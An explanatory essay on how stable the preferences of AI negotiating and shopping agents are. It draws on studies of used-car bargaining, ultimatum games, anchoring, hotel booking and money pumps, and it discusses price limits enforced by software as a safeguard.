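Someone who lets a model bargain or shop for them may see only the finished deal, whereas a student who asks a model for advice can check the reply before acting on it. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale.

### What a negotiator needs to know

A negotiator needs a reservation price, the worst price at which a deal is still better than no deal. Suppose a model is selling someone's car, and a dealer has offered $18,000. The owner's reservation price is then $18,000, since any buyer who pays more leaves the owner better off.

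Now suppose the model estimates this figure itself, and the estimate depends on how the instructions describe the car. Under one description, the model estimates $19,000, so it turns down a private offer of $18,600 and the owner loses $600. Under another, equally accurate description, it estimates $17,000, so it accepts an offer of $17,300 and the owner loses $700. The owner loses money in both cases, even though the two estimates average $18,000.

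Most deals also involve terms other than price, so a negotiator needs to know how much of one to give up for another. Suppose a firm is ordering a machine and values each week of earlier delivery at $200. If its agent values a week at $100 under one wording and $300 under another, it might accept $150 to wait an extra week and later pay $250 to get the week back, leaving the firm with its original delivery date and $100 less.

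### Bargaining over a used car

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that would bargain over a used Toyota. Each person wrote instructions for a buyer and a seller, and could test them in simulations first. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000. Each person's bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 difference their agents won, so everyone had the same goal.

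When AI models bargained for people based on their written instructions, the results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas, reports that knowing who wrote the instructions predicted 73% of the variation. Differences between the instruction texts explained 63%, and measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience explained about 17%. Using a different AI model made little difference.

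However, these people's instructions differed in substance as well as wording. One person might tell an agent to hold out for a low price, while another might tell it to split the difference. The prompts also differed in substance in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), which reports a competition with more than 120,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts the competitors had refined. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers could paraphrase one person's instructions several times and compare the spread of prices across the paraphrases with the spread across repeated runs of one version.

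### Offers and minimum shares

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, directly asked six models for their reservation price in the ultimatum game, meaning the lowest share they would accept when a refusal leaves both players with nothing. The models also proposed how to divide sums from $10 to $10,000. They played for themselves or on behalf of a person, against a person or another AI.

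| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Results varied widely between the situations included in these averages. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but advised a person to offer about 20%. Its reservation price, the smallest share it would accept, also varied. Araujo and Uhlig's fitted equation puts its minimum share of $10,000 when playing for itself at about 53% if an AI makes the offer and close to zero if a person does, so it would refuse $3,000 from an AI but accept it from a person. When it decided for a person, its minimum stayed below 10% whoever made the offer.

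Someone who cares about fairness might reasonably respond differently when the stakes or the players change, because the situation itself has changed and not just its wording. A conflict between what a model offers and what it would accept is harder to defend. The DeepSeek model advised people to offer an AI 10%, but in the AI's place it would have refused anything below a minimum that ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the stakes. A user who followed its advice against a copy of the same model would have got nothing.

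The models mostly justified generous offers as a way to avoid refusal. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9. That earns at most $1, which an even split would match on average with only a 20% chance of acceptance. The risk of refusal doesn't explain every model's offers, however. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that only five of ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse.

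### Anchoring by the first offer

Anchoring is the tendency of later judgments to shift toward an initial number. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of 161 items from online classified ads, with copies of the same model as buyer and seller. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price, and in another they also warned the buyer about this tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

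They scored each deal by where its price was relative to the buyer's and seller's targets. The table converts the average scores into prices for a hypothetical item that the buyer hopes to get for $100 and the seller hopes to sell for $200.

| Model | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $173 | $199 | $194 |
| GPT-4 | $156 | $194 | $185 |
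| Llama 3 70B | $141 | $185 | $171 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | $169 | $197 | $183 |

The high opening raised the price by $26 to $44, and the warning undid less than half of the increase. Two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, were less susceptible as buyers.

This is good evidence that a seller can profit from opening high, but weaker evidence that the buyer's valuation changed. The buyers had a target price but no maximum, so paying $199 broke no limit. A seller told to open high may also concede less later.

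An opening price can also be evidence of what the seller will accept. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated negotiations, randomises how harsh the counterpart's first offer is, so the offer gives some evidence of the counterpart's reservation price but doesn't reveal it exactly. A sensible buyer may therefore expect to pay more after a high opening. But if the offer reveals nothing about the item itself, the most the buyer is willing to pay should stay the same. Experimenters could ask the buyer for both the expected price and the maximum before and after the first offer.

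None of these bargaining experiments compares prompts that describe the same payoffs as gains or as losses. In the car negotiation, two prompts could give the same dealer price, with one describing each dollar below $22,000 as a saving and the other describing each dollar above $18,000 as a loss. If the agent's highest acceptable price differed between the two, the cause would be the wording, not the strategy.

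### Booking hotels

Researchers can infer how much a shopping agent values a feature from the options it picks. If club access raises the log-odds of choosing a room by b, and each extra dollar lowers them by a, the agent values club access at b/a dollars. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* used this method on 240 choices between rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. When Reusens and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, the estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed fairly close together. Those for GPT-4o spread more widely, and some for Llama 3.3 70B became negative.

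Longer descriptions also raised the models' valuations. Llama valued club access at HK$1,874 when the prompt mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, and at HK$864 when it didn't. A sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled Gemini's valuation of a harbour view and more than quadrupled the other two models' valuations. The short and long descriptions are not equivalent, since breakfast has value, but hotels write their own descriptions and could use this sensitivity to sell more expensive rooms.

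Some of the estimates are absurd. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Price hardly affected these choices, so calculating the estimate meant dividing by a number close to zero.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 choices between hotels in New York. Five models nearly always picked the first hotel listed. Of the rest, 20 had reliable estimates of how much they would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review score. At a price of $250 a night, these ranged from $68 to $1,071, while estimates from studies of human bookings are no more than about $61. A model can therefore choose very consistently and still overpay by its client's standards.

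Kireyev also varied the prompt format for six models, for example by listing the price first, adding a client's persona or asking for reasoning. The models still favoured higher scores and, with one negligible exception, lower prices. Their order from thriftiest to most quality-seeking also stayed similar, but the dollar values changed a lot. Asking for reasoning cut the value Phi-4 Mini placed on a review point from $1,020 to $147, and adding the persona raised Gemma 2 9B's from $70 to $215.

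Kireyev's explanation is that the format changes how sharply a model chooses, but not which option it favors. But sharper choices can't explain the change in dollar values, because they leave the ratio of the two weights unchanged. In an invented example of what can happen instead, hotel A costs $250 and scores 8.0, while hotel B costs $300 and scores 8.5.

| Case | Weight on a review point | Weight on log price | Value of a point at $250 | Chance of booking B |
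|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 2 | 2 | $250 | 65% |
| Sharper choices | 4 | 4 | $250 | 78% |
| Different trade-off | 1 | 4 | $62.50 | 44% |

The model prefers better reviews and lower prices in all three cases, so the direction of each preference is stable. But in the last case it usually books the other hotel. The results on format and paraphrasing can therefore both be true. A client can rely on such a model to avoid a hotel that is both more expensive and worse reviewed, but not to judge how much extra a better-reviewed hotel is worth.

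### Preferences inferred from games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares preferences inferred from one-shot tasks with those inferred from games of one to five rounds. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B completed 15 types of choice task (ten established and five new), such as dividing money and paying for an environmental benefit. They also played three games in which players contribute to a common good, prevent a shared loss or draw on a limited resource.

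Abels and colleagues assumed that a model values an outcome at

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

where X is the model's own earnings, Y its partner's and E the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure how much it cares about money, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of its concern for money that goes to the partner. They also estimated habits such as repeating the last move or planning only one step ahead, so that a mistake would not look like a preference.

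Without instructions about what to value, all three models had an a of about one half in the one-shot tasks and close to zero in every game. For example, suppose a model can give up 4 tokens so that its partner gains 8. If we ignore inequality and the environment, this trade is worth 2m to the model when a is one half, so it should agree, but −4m when a is zero, so it should refuse. The models also gave the environment less weight in the games. The difference between the one-shot tasks and the games persisted in the final round, when the models had no later rounds to plan for.

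When Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 different sets of priorities, estimates from one game usually predicted those from another game better than the one-shot tasks did. Some of this agreement, however, comes from giving the models the same instructions in both games.

The models could behave differently in the tasks and the games without contradicting themselves. Some one-shot tasks involved real causes, such as retiring European emission permits, whereas the games used abstract environmental units. The partners in the games also followed fixed rules that the prompt disclosed, which may have made them seem less like people who could benefit. Each game had only one description, so the study doesn't test whether equivalent wordings produce the same choices. It suggests that someone choosing an agent for a negotiation should test it in negotiations instead of relying on a questionnaire.

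### The money pump

Economists often use a money pump to show why inconsistent preferences are costly. Suppose an agent starts with Z and will pay $10 each time it can swap what it has for something it prefers. It prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

1. A trader offers Y for Z and $10, and the agent accepts.
2. The trader offers X for Y and $10, and the agent accepts.
3. The trader offers Z for X and $10, and the agent accepts.

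The agent has Z again and is $30 poorer, and the trader can start over. If the agent's preference depends on how the options are described, the trader needs only two options, described one way to sell the first swap and another way to reverse it. The trader can also exploit a gap between the agent's prices and its choices. Suppose an agent values a risky bet at $5 and a safe one at $4, but picks the safe one when it compares them. The trader sells it the risky bet for $5, swaps that for the safe bet and buys the safe bet back for $4, leaving the agent $1 poorer.

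A trader would struggle to make much money this way. Cycles are rare when models choose between investments, and they are most likely among options the model values almost equally, so the agent would pay very little for each swap. The trader also has to find a cycle, and fifteen items form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three that could each be one. A trader with access to the same model could test every pair in advance, which would be much harder with a human buyer, but the client's private instructions might change the model's choices. Most purchases also can't be reversed for a small fee, and a program that records its trades could refuse to buy back the same item at a loss.

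A seller has easier ways to exploit an unstable agent than using a preference cycle. The five models in PriceBench that favoured the first listing picked it 88% to 100% of the time, so a booking site could steer them on a single purchase just by reordering the page.

### Written limits and numerical scores

A client may not need a model with stable preferences if something else keeps the decisions consistent. Someone selling a car can set a minimum of $18,000 and have ordinary software block any lower sale, however the buyer words the offer. Similarly, a firm ordering a machine can have software add $200 to each offer's price for every week of delay and choose the lowest total. The model then only has to find offers and argue for better ones.

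Instructions alone provide some of this stability. When the prompt described the guest as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the cheaper room every time. Always choosing the cheaper room is consistent, but it would also mean giving up free cancellation to save a trivial sum. In the games that Abels and colleagues studied, instructions reliably separated selfish agents from generous ones but conveyed finer trade-offs poorly. Agents whose instructions implied a weight of one third on money averaged 0.47, and those whose instructions implied one half averaged 0.48.

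The car experiment can't show whether strict limits help, because Imas and colleagues gave participants examples of good and bad instructions, and according to Bronevetsky the bad ones set strict minimum or maximum prices. A limit also doesn't make an agent a good bargainer. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), any price from $225,000 to $235,000 was acceptable to both sides, but GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini revealed their reservation prices early when selling. An agent that does this may stay within its limit but get a price barely better than that limit.

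A stable valuation can even be easier to exploit. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) described a customer in words to a buying agent and had a seller estimate from the conversation how much the customer would pay. The estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the true figure. After comparing this agent with one that had a numerical budget and instructions to keep it confidential, they conclude that the agent leaks the information because it plays the customer faithfully, not because it fails to follow instructions, and that better prompts can't stop the leak.

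To test the counterargument directly, researchers could give agents the same client and offers under several equivalent wordings. One group would have only a description of what the client wants, a second would also have a written limit and scoring rule, and a third would have software that enforces both. Researchers could then compare how much the final deals vary and how much the client gains in each group.

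Someone still has to set the price limits for an agent's negotiation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and their answers shaped the instructions for the agents that traded for them. If people form their prices during the interview, the wording of the questions can shift those limits before bargaining starts. A limit is safer when it comes from a fact outside the conversation, such as the dealer's offer of $18,000.
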